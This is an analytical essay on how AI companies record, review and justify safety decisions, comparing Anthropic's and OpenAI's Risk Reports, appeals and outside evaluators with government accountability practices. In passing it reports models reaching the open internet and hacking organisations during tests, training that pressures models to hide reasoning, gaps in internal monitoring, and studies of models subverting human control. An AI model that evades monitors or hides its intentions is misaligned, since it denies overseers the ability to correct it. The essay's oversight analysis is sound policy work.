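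Anthropic's low rate of overturning bans on appeal could mean that its bans are usually correct, that its reviewers rarely change a colleague's decision, or that banned users cannot explain themselves well without knowing why they were banned. The comparison is also uneven, since removing a post is different from closing an account, and many of Anthropic's bans may involve fake accounts or people in countries it doesn't serve. The best way to find out whether the bans are correct would be to recheck a random sample, including some that nobody appealed.

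The figures also cover only bans. They exclude scientists whose requests the filter refused or whose questions went to a weaker model, although such decisions are probably much more common than bans.

OpenAI publishes less on this subject in its main report, *Trust & transparency*. For the first half of 2026, the report gives figures on government requests for data and on reports of child abuse material, but no totals for bans, appeals or referrals to the police. OpenAI reports on users' complaints in the EU in separate spreadsheets that accompany its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*.

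OpenAI's promises to users are also rather weak. In April 2026 it wrote that it reviews appeals, but its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), updated a week later, says only that the company "may" notify a user of its reasons and "may" reassess a decision. The page does not list refusing an exemption as an enforcement action, so an unsuccessful applicant for trusted access may have no formal appeal. In the forum post *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a user quotes OpenAI's support staff as saying that they could not reopen a final decision, even if the company had since fixed a wider problem that might have affected it.

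An outside reviewer would help only if the company shared the evidence. The Appeals Centre settles disputes between users and social media platforms in the EU. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, the platforms do not provide the content the centre needs to judge their decisions. AI companies would have an even better excuse for refusing, because chatbot conversations are often more private than posts. A user who appeals could solve much of this problem by consenting to share the conversations.

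No appeals system would have helped in the Tumbler Ridge case. Van Rootselaar could have appealed against her ban, but the people she later killed did not know about the decision not to call the police, so they had no chance to challenge it. Someone inside the company would have to do that for them. OpenAI could let any reviewer who disagrees with a decision not to refer a user to the police send the case to a second group, which would decide without knowing the first group's conclusion. This would have taken little extra work, since a dozen people were already arguing about the account.

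## How the judgments are recorded

Public agencies often have to record more about their decisions than OpenAI has disclosed about the Tumbler Ridge account.

### What an agency writes down

When a US federal agency approves a major project, such as a mine on public land, it usually issues a "record of decision". Regulations from 1978 required the agency to state its decision, the alternatives it considered, the factors it weighed, and whether it had done everything practicable to limit environmental harm. The responsible official signs and dates the record, and the agency keeps the evidence on file. The White House council that wrote those regulations withdrew them in 2025, but agencies still issue these records under their own procedures.

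Courts use the record of a decision to review it. Reasons written afterwards tend to fit whatever has happened since. In 1971 the US Supreme Court heard a challenge to a motorway through Overton Park in Memphis. The transport secretary had approved the route without giving reasons, and the government's lawyers later supplied some in affidavits. The Court found the affidavits inadequate and ordered a review based on the evidence the secretary had at the time.

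Records also help officials be consistent. An American agency can change how it interprets a rule, but courts expect it to acknowledge and explain the change, so it has to know how it read the rule before. Agencies can also learn by comparing records, as researchers did when they found the asylum officer who had refused every Chinese applicant.

An AI company's finding about a threshold rarely reaches a court. The people most likely to use a record of it are the company's directors and staff, outside researchers, and whoever makes the next decision.

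### What AI companies write down, and who can read it

Anthropic's rules on records are the most detailed. The table lists the main documents.

| Anthropic's record | What it contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Tests and safety findings for a new model | Everyone |
| Risk Report, public version | Risks from the company's models, and its reasons for continuing | Everyone |
| Risk Report, minimally redacted | The same, with less removed | All staff with regular clearance |
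| Risk Report, unredacted | The full text | At least 200 employees |
| Internal feedback | Colleagues' criticisms of the draft report | The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the Board and the Trust |
| Policy changelog | Changes to the framework, often with reasons | Everyone |
| Noncompliance file | Staff reports of possible violations, and what the company found | Not public as a rule. The Board gets quarterly updates |

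A Risk Report must appear every three to six months and describe the situation on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. The August 2026 report's coverage date was 30 days before publication. If the next report comes six months later, readers will by then be relying on information that is seven months old, apart from any updates on individual models.

Until July 2026, Anthropic had to give the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. It then reduced the requirement to 200 people because the company was growing and some of the material was highly sensitive. Anthropic relies on these readers to object if the public version leaves out too much. The policy does not specify who chooses them or whether they must include the people who ran the tests.

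Anthropic can redact material for reasons that include complying with the law and protecting intellectual property, public safety or someone's privacy. It must disclose each redaction and aim to justify it briefly. This can still leave readers with very little information. One entry in the February report's contents list reads only "[Appendix redacted]". For a pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) described a stricter test, under which it removed commercially sensitive text only if the public benefit of publishing it did not justify the disclosure. Under the current policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to weigh those interests, but not every report gets an outside review.

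In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each category of risk and its reasons for deploying a model. OpenAI may redact or summarise this material, and the framework does not require it to mark what it has removed. OpenAI also documents the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning internally, and employees can ask for a summary. Google DeepMind promises the public less in its 2025 framework. It aims to inform governments if a model reaches a threshold and poses a serious unmitigated risk. In practice it also publishes model cards, and it published a separate report on how Gemini 3 Pro performed against the framework.

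These documents are hard to compare because each company chooses its own format. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an exception. It assesses the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks.

### Anthropic's August report against the agency standard

The August 2026 Risk Report is a good document to score because few AI companies have published anything as candid. The table covers the usual contents of an agency's record and adds three tests that matter for interpretation.

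| Test | What the report provides | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Risk ratings, and a conclusion that the benefits of continuing outweigh the costs | Met |
| Evidence | 186 pages of it, though Anthropic redacted one informative incident in full | Mostly met |
| Reasons | Detailed arguments, including eight numbered claims about misalignment | Mostly met |
| Alternatives rejected | Anthropic explains why it rejected a "very low" rating for misalignment. Its reasons for keeping Model 2 internal are less clear | Partly met |
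| Date | Coverage and publication dates. The policy does not require the date of approval | Partly met |
| Responsible official | The title page names nobody. The policy identifies two offices | By office only |
| Interpretive rulings | An opening section explains changes to two thresholds | Partly met |
| Dissents | Readers learn that senior staff disagreed about a rating, but not who they were | Partly met |
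| Use as precedent | Later reports can cite the numbered claims, but need not follow them | Weak |

A company could easily supply the missing names. It might reasonably protect junior testers from publicity, but the chief executive is already a public figure, and the Responsible Scaling Officer is a senior executive. More than one person has held the officer's post, so a reader who knows only the title may not know whose judgment the report reflects.

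The dissent entered the record through a review by Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave the model access to internal documents, code and Slack channels, and asked it whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review, which took 24 minutes, described the decision to raise the rating from "very low" to "low" as "genuinely contested inside the company" and one part of the section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not have time to revise the section to address them fully.

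A review of Claude models by a Claude model is not independent, as the review acknowledged, but a model can read thousands of internal messages that no director would have time to read. A human dissenter could still explain an objection better than a model reconstructing it from Slack. Anthropic could let the people who argued for "very low" write a page explaining why, as judges do in dissenting opinions.

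### Whether a later decision could cite an earlier one

A precedent is useful only if its terms keep their meaning. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic has a strict definition separating "very low" risk from "low". In the summary of its February report, Anthropic rated three of its four risks as some version of "very low" but wrote underneath that each was "low", so someone citing the report in August could have chosen either phrase.

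Changes to thresholds cause a similar difficulty. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote in August that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the revised threshold for novel weapons. The models might have met the previous threshold, which covered models that could "significantly help" an attacker, but readers have to compare documents to see this.

Anthropic's July 2026 changelog entry on AI that merely offsets a slowdown is a good interpretive ruling because it gives the question, the answer and the reason. In the April entry on its policy updates page, Anthropic addressed an ambiguity that readers had pointed out. The old text could have meant doubling AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and the company confirmed that it meant the first. However, Anthropic describes the revision on that page as not significantly changing the policy's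 substance, while in the changelog it refers to "some substantive changes" to the same threshold.

OpenAI put its most disputed interpretation, about long-range autonomy, in a note in the system card for a single coding model, which is not where a reader would naturally look first. The US tax authority handles this better. It publishes numbered rulings that each apply the law to a set of facts, so taxpayers and officials can cite them later. An AI company could keep a similar list, recording each question, the answer, the reasons, the date and the name of whoever decided. It would need only a few entries a year.

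Anthropic treats its past statements about safeguards as partly binding. If a Risk Report describes a protection, the company must keep its practice consistent with that description or track and report noteworthy changes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording, target date and stated confidence of public goals that the company has completed or changed. No comparable rule covers interpretations, so the Responsible Scaling Officer can read a clause differently next year without mentioning the earlier reading.

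### What the records have revealed

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four lapses. It had replaced its autonomy tests without updating the policy, and it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for.

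Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, which is believable. It began tracking the gaps in response to the missing techniques, but it responded to the other three lapses by changing the policy. For example, it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The three-month deadline may well have been too short, as Anthropic argued, because it encouraged rushed work. But a record of lapses can lead a company to relax its rules as easily as to improve its conduct, so readers have reason to check which has happened.

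The August 2026 report disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop people from getting help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but much of the screening was not good enough to stop even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have alerted reviewers.

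Anthropic then used another of its models to search every message people had sent. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. They could read them only because the raw transcripts had survived. The finding is reassuring about the people who used the platforms, but less so about the company's controls. Anthropic concluded that it probably had other gaps it did not know about.

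The gap also exposed a mistake in an earlier record. Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its February report, so in August it changed the February rating from "very low" to "low". Outsiders can now see both the error and its cause, as a good record should allow.

The disclosures about internet access were less clear. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reported the company's announcement of 30 July, two weeks before the Risk Report. Mowshowitz understood 141,006 as the number of test runs with unintended access. But the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress from Texas, described it in a letter to Anthropic as the number of runs the company had reviewed. The office also asked which models and period the review covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm there were only three incidents.

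Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) reports that by September, Anthropic had scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models reached the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes wider monitoring and new practices for partners. These are sensible responses, but Anthropic should have made clear what its main number counted, because two careful readers understood it differently.

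Repeated disclosures can also reveal a pattern. Anthropic has mistakenly let its training process score a model's private reasoning several times, which could teach the model to hide its intentions there. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects these incidents from the company's own documents. It includes an earlier report that about 8 per cent of the Mythos model's reasoning had been exposed to this scoring. In August, Anthropic put the share of affected training episodes for Mythos Preview at 5.1 per cent. The two figures may measure different things, but a company should explain how a later record relates to an earlier one.

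Anthropic looks worse than its competitors partly because it publishes more. The Next Web found that no rival had disclosed anything comparable about its own safeguards, but their silence isn't evidence of fewer lapses. The August report slightly improved Mowshowitz's opinion of Anthropic.

### The case for secrecy and what it costs

Some secrecy is justified. A detailed account of how a filter fails would help people get around it. Publishing research methods could help competitors go faster, which was Anthropic's reason for withholding much of METR's evidence on acceleration.

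Unlike public agencies, AI companies also have reason to withhold details because their models may learn from what they publish. In August Anthropic acknowledged that some of its internal monitoring could be disabled in simple ways. Its models did not mention these when asked to guess the system's most important weaknesses. A published description of them could end up in a later model's training data. Anthropic had already accidentally trained several models on published transcripts from an experiment about deceptive behaviour, partly because it had misconfigured the filters meant to exclude them.

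But secrecy also protects a company from embarrassment, and outsiders cannot easily tell when it is doing so. Anthropic redacted one incident in full from the August report, although a review by its own model rated that incident among the most informative about alignment. The review suggested that the company could have published an abstract version. Anthropic may have had a good reason for refusing, but readers have not seen it and so cannot judge it.

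Some subjects also need more secrecy than others. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had access to the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it removed nothing. For its study of acceleration, where the redactions were extensive, METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Companies could include such a table in their own reports. Readers would learn far more from it than from redactions alone, and in most cases it would not reveal the redacted information.

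### Whether fuller records make people write defensively

People who expect strangers to read their words may write less honestly. They may leave out doubts or settle the real argument in an unrecorded conversation. Anthropic's statements about acceleration fit this worry, since Anthropic admitted only in the private version that the speed-up might exceed a factor of two.

The best evidence from government comes from the US Federal Reserve. In 1993 the members of its interest-rate committee learned that transcripts of their past meetings existed, and the Fed agreed to publish transcripts with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) analysed the language of the same meetings. They also found more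 conformity, but newer members seemed to prepare better, and this benefit appeared to outweigh the harm.

British evidence is more reassuring. Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover (2010) studied the effects of the UK's Freedom of Information Act on central government and found little sign that it had made officials less frank on paper, although many people believed it had. Such an effect is hard to detect, however, because researchers cannot count the memos that officials chose not to write.

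The Fed studies concern word-for-word transcripts, which are much more intrusive than a statement of reasons. The studies are a good argument against publishing every Slack message about a threshold, but a weak one against publishing the decision-maker's name, the main objections and the answers to them. A company could publish more sensitive material after a delay, as the Fed does. The Fed's five years would be too long in AI, but a year or two might be enough, since many commercial secrets about a model probably lose most of their value by then. Some staff would still write more cautiously because they knew the text would eventually be published.

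## Checks that depend on the company's consent

Readers of a Risk Report can criticise a company's decisions, but the company doesn't have to answer them. Mark Bovens set a higher standard in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a superior, a court or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

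The consequences can be informal, such as a damaged reputation. A forum may also rely on someone else to impose them. An audit office, for example, usually cannot punish the agency it examines, but it reports to a parliament that can.

AI companies have created their own versions of many checks that public agencies face. The table is based on Anthropic's July 2026 policy and on the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in early 2025.

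| Check | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by superiors | The Board and the Trust receive approved Risk Reports | The board can reverse decisions | Internal councils approve response plans |
| Internal audit | Regular internal reviews, by unnamed staff | None named | A safety council periodically reviews how the company applies the framework |
| Formal dissent | Colleagues' criticism of a report goes to the Board | None named | None named |
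| Staff reporting | Anonymous reports, with quarterly updates to the Board | A policy on raising concerns, with an anonymous hotline | Google's general channels |
| Outside review of procedure | About once a year | None promised | None promised |
| Outside review of substance | Compulsory in narrow cases, or when the Trust asks | Testing by third parties when OpenAI thinks a model warrants it | At the company's discretion |

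### Boards and trustees

In government, a superior can usually change a caseworker's decision, and the minister at the top answers to the legislature. Anthropic's Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust also sit above the executives who decide, but they normally see a Risk Report only after those executives have approved it.

On 29 April 2026, Anthropic authorised the Trust to request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, gave it the power to approve the reviewers, and formally required regular briefings for the trustees. These changes gave the trustees a useful way to question these decisions, because their other main power, replacing directors, is too drastic for a dispute about one clause.

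However, the review can be private, so the public might never learn that the trustees had doubts. It also starts late, since Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the Board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. Anthropic hopes eventually to have outside reviews finished before the Board and the Trust consider a report.

The Trust does not appear to have announced any request. A minister who declined to order an inquiry might have to defend that choice in parliament. The trustees choose their own successors and don't have to defend their decisions in any comparable forum.

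### Internal auditors and inspectors general

A 1978 US law put inspectors general in major federal agencies. With few exceptions, the head of an agency cannot stop its inspector general from carrying out an audit. Inspectors general report to Congress twice a year, and the agency's head can add comments but cannot change the report. The president can still dismiss them, and in January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed about 17 without giving Congress the notice that the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

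Many large companies have internal auditors, who check whether the company's controls work and report to the board rather than to executives. Jonas Schuett's *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) argued that they could find ineffective risk management, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and act as a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett thought internal audit might not be enough but called it an obvious first step.

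An internal auditor would have had a good chance of finding the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Checking that a control operates everywhere it should is ordinary audit work and doesn't require an opinion on what "significantly help" means. Auditors would add much less to an argument about a threshold, because that takes expertise in biology or AI research.

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team provides that kind of criticism. In 2025 it wrote its own review of a draft report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the company's work, and Anthropic gave METR both the review and the draft. But the team works for the company whose arguments it criticises, and the policy doesn't give it its own channel for reporting to the Board.

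### Disagreement without an accusation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a formal procedure for employees who think the agency has reached the wrong conclusion. The employee submits a written "differing professional opinion". A panel examines it, usually with three members, one of whom comes from a list the employee proposes. A senior manager then decides and gives reasons. The employee can appeal to the top of the agency and ask the NRC to publish the file.

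In 2013 Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure to argue that the plant should shut down until its operator showed that the equipment could survive stronger shaking from nearby faults. The panel disagreed, as did the official who heard the appeal in 2014. The plant stayed open, but the NRC published the file, so anyone can read Peck's argument and the agency's answer.

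The procedure has two limits. The NRC judges objections to its own decisions. Peck also waited more than a year for a final answer, and by then an AI company would probably have replaced the disputed model.

Anthropic has part of such a system, because the Board and the Trust see colleagues' criticism of a Risk Report. But nobody has to answer an objector in writing, and the objector can't appeal. The channel for reporting violations doesn't help much either, because a tester who thinks that everyone followed the policy and still reached the wrong conclusion has no violation to report. Senior staff seem to have had this kind of disagreement when they argued about whether to rate the risk of misalignment "very low" or "low".

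A company could run a faster version of the NRC's procedure. Three colleagues, one chosen by the dissenter, could answer an objection in two weeks, and the company could attach both the objection and the answer to its next report. A company makes so few determinations a year that this would take little time. A release would not have to wait for the answer, so the procedure should address OpenAI's worry about advisers who "filibuster".

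### Reports of broken rules

Anthropic's staff can report possible violations of the policy anonymously or under their own names. The company promises to investigate promptly, correct any violation it confirms, document the report and its findings, and protect the person who reported it from retaliation. The Board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, so executives cannot keep a complaint from directors by dismissing it. If Anthropic confirms a violation that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the Board promptly but only "may" tell the public.

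Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry. It has since published its policy on raising concerns, and in its Preparedness Framework it promises to track and investigate reported violations, though it doesn't promise to update its board on them regularly.

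A federal employee can usually take a complaint to someone outside the agency's chain of command. The most independent recipient named in Anthropic's policy is a member of the Board, who is designated only for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic could easily add the Trust as a recipient, since its members have no financial stake in the company.

Outsiders also learn little from the number of complaints. When METR asked in 2025 whether anyone had reported a violation related to sabotage risks, Anthropic replied that nobody had. That could mean there were no violations, that nobody noticed any, or that staff did not trust the reporting channel.

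### The yearly review of procedure

Anthropic promises to commission a third party about once a year to assess whether it kept to the policy's "main procedural commitments". The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could check whether a Risk Report appeared on time, whether at least 200 employees received the full text and whether the Board got its quarterly updates. The reviewer would not consider whether "less than a factor of 2" was a fair description of Anthropic's estimate, or whether the evidence justified a finding, so a company could pass even if the two required executives had approved an unreasonable conclusion.

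Anthropic first promised these reviews in October 2024, so it should probably have commissioned two by now. None appears to be public, and the policy does not require Anthropic to publish them. Anthropic found the four lapses it disclosed in 2024 through its own review.

In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Aidan Homewood and colleagues considered how such reviews might work. They thought reviews could make companies follow their frameworks more closely and reassure outsiders, but might be expensive, leak sensitive information or damage a company's reputation. They proposed versions ranging from minimal to comprehensive, depending on who does the review, what the reviewer sees, what the company publishes and how the findings affect its decisions.

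A review that nobody outside the company can read gives outsiders almost no reassurance. Anthropic could publish a single page naming the reviewer, the commitments and any that the company had missed. This would reveal few secrets, because the commitments are already public.

### What METR could see and publish

Congress requires a standing committee of experts to review applications for reactor licences, and the committee makes its advice public. METR, by contrast, can review an AI company only with the company's consent, so the terms of its access matter a great deal. When it tested GPT-4 and an early version of Claude in 2023, it worked under nondisclosure agreements and asked people not to describe the work as an audit. The table shows the terms of three later reviews at Anthropic.

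| | Sabotage report, October 2025 | Misalignment section of the August 2026 report | Automated research, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewers saw | The unredacted draft, an internal review, answers to written questions and one staff interview | The internal version of the report | The private version of the report, internal data and about 15 staff interviews |
| Anthropic's power over the text | Review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement | Veto or redaction | Redaction of any non-public information |
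| Could the reviewers disclose how Anthropic used that power? | They did | They did | Yes, and whether their findings depended on redacted material |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The 2025 review shows why it helps for a reviewer to be able to ask questions. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide its abilities. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's private reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

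METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether their answers would match. It interviewed only one before publication, and it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the new model. METR acknowledged that its methods would not hold up against a company trying to game the review.

By November 2026 METR had much better access. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, using data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

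Anthropic had little reason to redact the 2025 review, which relied on less sensitive evidence. The more a reviewer learns about a company's research, the more the company may want to withhold. METR's right to disclose redactions was therefore probably the most valuable of its terms in November. It allowed METR to tell readers that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. Otherwise, readers might have thought the published evidence was the whole case.

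### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR had begun work on these terms by 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks.

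Boero (2026) writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions of the six independent evaluators. EconoTimes notes that the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. The evaluators can therefore publish an unwelcome judgment but may be unable to show readers the evidence for it.

The main argument for embedding evaluators is that many risks arise before a model is finished. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development. It adds that the danger also depends on a company's own practices, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. An outsider who can only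 send questions to a finished model cannot learn about those practices.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI. The team will study whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can detect such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If all six work full time, they will do about two person-years of work, compared with roughly half a person-year for METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic.

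Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access Sam Altman had pledged on 12 September. Apollo Research's access is "scoped", meaning OpenAI limits it to agreed areas. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

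The heads of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have also called for embedded evaluators, according to AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Their companies do not appear to have announced comparable arrangements yet.

Under the letter's fairly demanding conditions, evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose the terms of their access and have no other significant business with the company. Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, which is hard to reconcile with the last condition because the two companies announced a multi-year partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to large businesses. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic for its survival, but it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that Anthropic also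 uses, is less of a concern.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least quarterly, and clear ways to escalate urgent findings. A four-month pilot is a reasonable start, but OpenAI could train and use an important new model soon after the evaluators leave.

Evaluators also need something definite to evaluate. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a company's specific safety claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of verification is premature, because companies rarely make claims precise enough to check and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra worries that the public will have to rely on evaluators' private judgment instead.

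Each position has merit for some claims. An evaluator with good access can establish whether monitoring covers all of a company's internal models. But calling the remaining risk "very low" is a judgment, and replacing the company's judgment with METR's would help readers only if they had good reason to trust METR more.

### Whether an invited reviewer can be independent

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

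Anthropic's policy has a similar rule for formal outside reviews. The reviewers, and anyone above them in their organisation, cannot have a family or romantic relationship with Anthropic's staff or share a home with them. The rule doesn't mention friendship. It also doesn't have to apply to reviews that Anthropic volunteers for, such as the one METR published in November. METR's finances are less of a worry because it relies on donations.

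Invited reviewers have disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its review of the February 2026 Risk Report, METR wrote that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In November METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed a threshold that the company believed they had not crossed. These serious criticisms are good evidence that a reviewer won't simply endorse whatever its host writes.

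These reviews are weaker evidence about the cases that matter most. In both of them, and in the 2025 review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Nobody knows how Anthropic would treat a reviewer who concluded, a week before a major release, that the model was too dangerous to use. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back might also soften a criticism without admitting it, and a company that expects a damning review can choose not to invite anyone.

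The early drafts of the 2025 review show how hard it is for readers to judge a reviewer's influence. One draft listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed 3 and 9. METR says that Anthropic's pre-publication check did not change its conclusions or tone, and that Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in its own report. A good review should lead to such fixes, but as a result the published version understates how much METR had found wrong.

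METR's November work may have had a larger effect, since Anthropic announced five days later that it had met its threshold for automated research. The company had already warned investors that this might happen, so the publication cannot be the whole explanation. But by then METR's staff had examined the same question inside the company.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because a bank cannot send its supervisors away. This difference is important, but legal authority does not guarantee independence either. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded colleagues who seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012. Segarra said she was dismissed because she refused to soften a critical finding, but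 the New York Fed denied this. Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may come to share their views, regardless of who pays them.

Anthropic could answer part of the objection without a new law. It could guarantee METR's access for a fixed period, such as two years, and let METR announce any attempt to restrict that access. Ending the arrangement early would then mean publicly breaking a commitment.

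After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators went further and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. The institute keeps its reports confidential, but the chief executives of other operators learn how each plant performed, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance premiums. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees found that this peer pressure improved safety, partly because everyone knew that one company's accident could ruin the rest. AI companies have a similar interest in each other's conduct. But Rees also found that the institute's influence depended partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant whose managers ignored the institute.

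## Checks backed by law

Once a law requires a company to follow its own framework, the company no longer makes the final decision about what the framework means, because a regulator can sue and a court then has to interpret the text. No court appears to have done this for an AI framework yet, so the closest guide is how American courts treat government agencies that interpret their own rules.

### Deference to an agency's reading of its own rule

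James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, first applied for disability benefits in 1982. The Department of Veterans Affairs refused because its psychiatrist had not found post-traumatic stress disorder. It accepted a new claim in 2006 but paid benefits only from that date. The department's own regulation allowed it to backdate benefits if it had overlooked "relevant" service records. Kisor produced two records of a battle he had fought in. The department said they were not relevant because it had refused his first claim for lack of a diagnosis, and nobody doubted that he had seen combat. An appeals court found both readings of "relevant" reasonable and accepted the department's.

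In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the US Supreme Court kept this kind of deference but sent the case back because the appeals court had deferred too quickly. A court must first study the rule's text, structure, history and purpose. It can defer only if the rule is still genuinely ambiguous and the agency's reading is reasonable. The reading must also be the agency's official position, draw on its expertise and reflect its "fair and considered judgment". A position the agency adopted to win a lawsuit does not qualify, nor does a new reading that unfairly surprises people.

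Even this limited deference may not last. In 2024 the Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, and deference on regulations now "stands on unstable ground", according to a post on the law blog Notice & Comment. In April 2026 the Court agreed to hear a case about deference to official commentary on sentencing guidelines, according to Bloomberg Government's *Justices to Consider Deference Courts Owe to Sentencing Guidance* (2026). The government argues in its brief, United States (2026), that courts should often still defer to the commentary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, wants the Court to overrule *Kisor*.

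### Whether a company could claim the same deference

*Kisor* concerns federal agencies, so an AI company could not rely on it directly. But its conditions are good tests of when to trust an author's reading of its own text.

| Condition | How a company's reading of its framework would fare |
|---|---|
| Genuine ambiguity | Often met, given words like "significantly". But a court would compare the clauses first, which would have hurt OpenAI in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex |
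| Reasonable reading | Usually met |
| Official position | Met if the responsible executive made a recorded ruling. A spokesperson's reply to a journalist would probably not count |
| Expertise | Strong on what a biology test shows, weak on which clause a condition belongs to |
| Considered judgment | The hardest to meet, because companies often announce a reading when they release the model that it permits |

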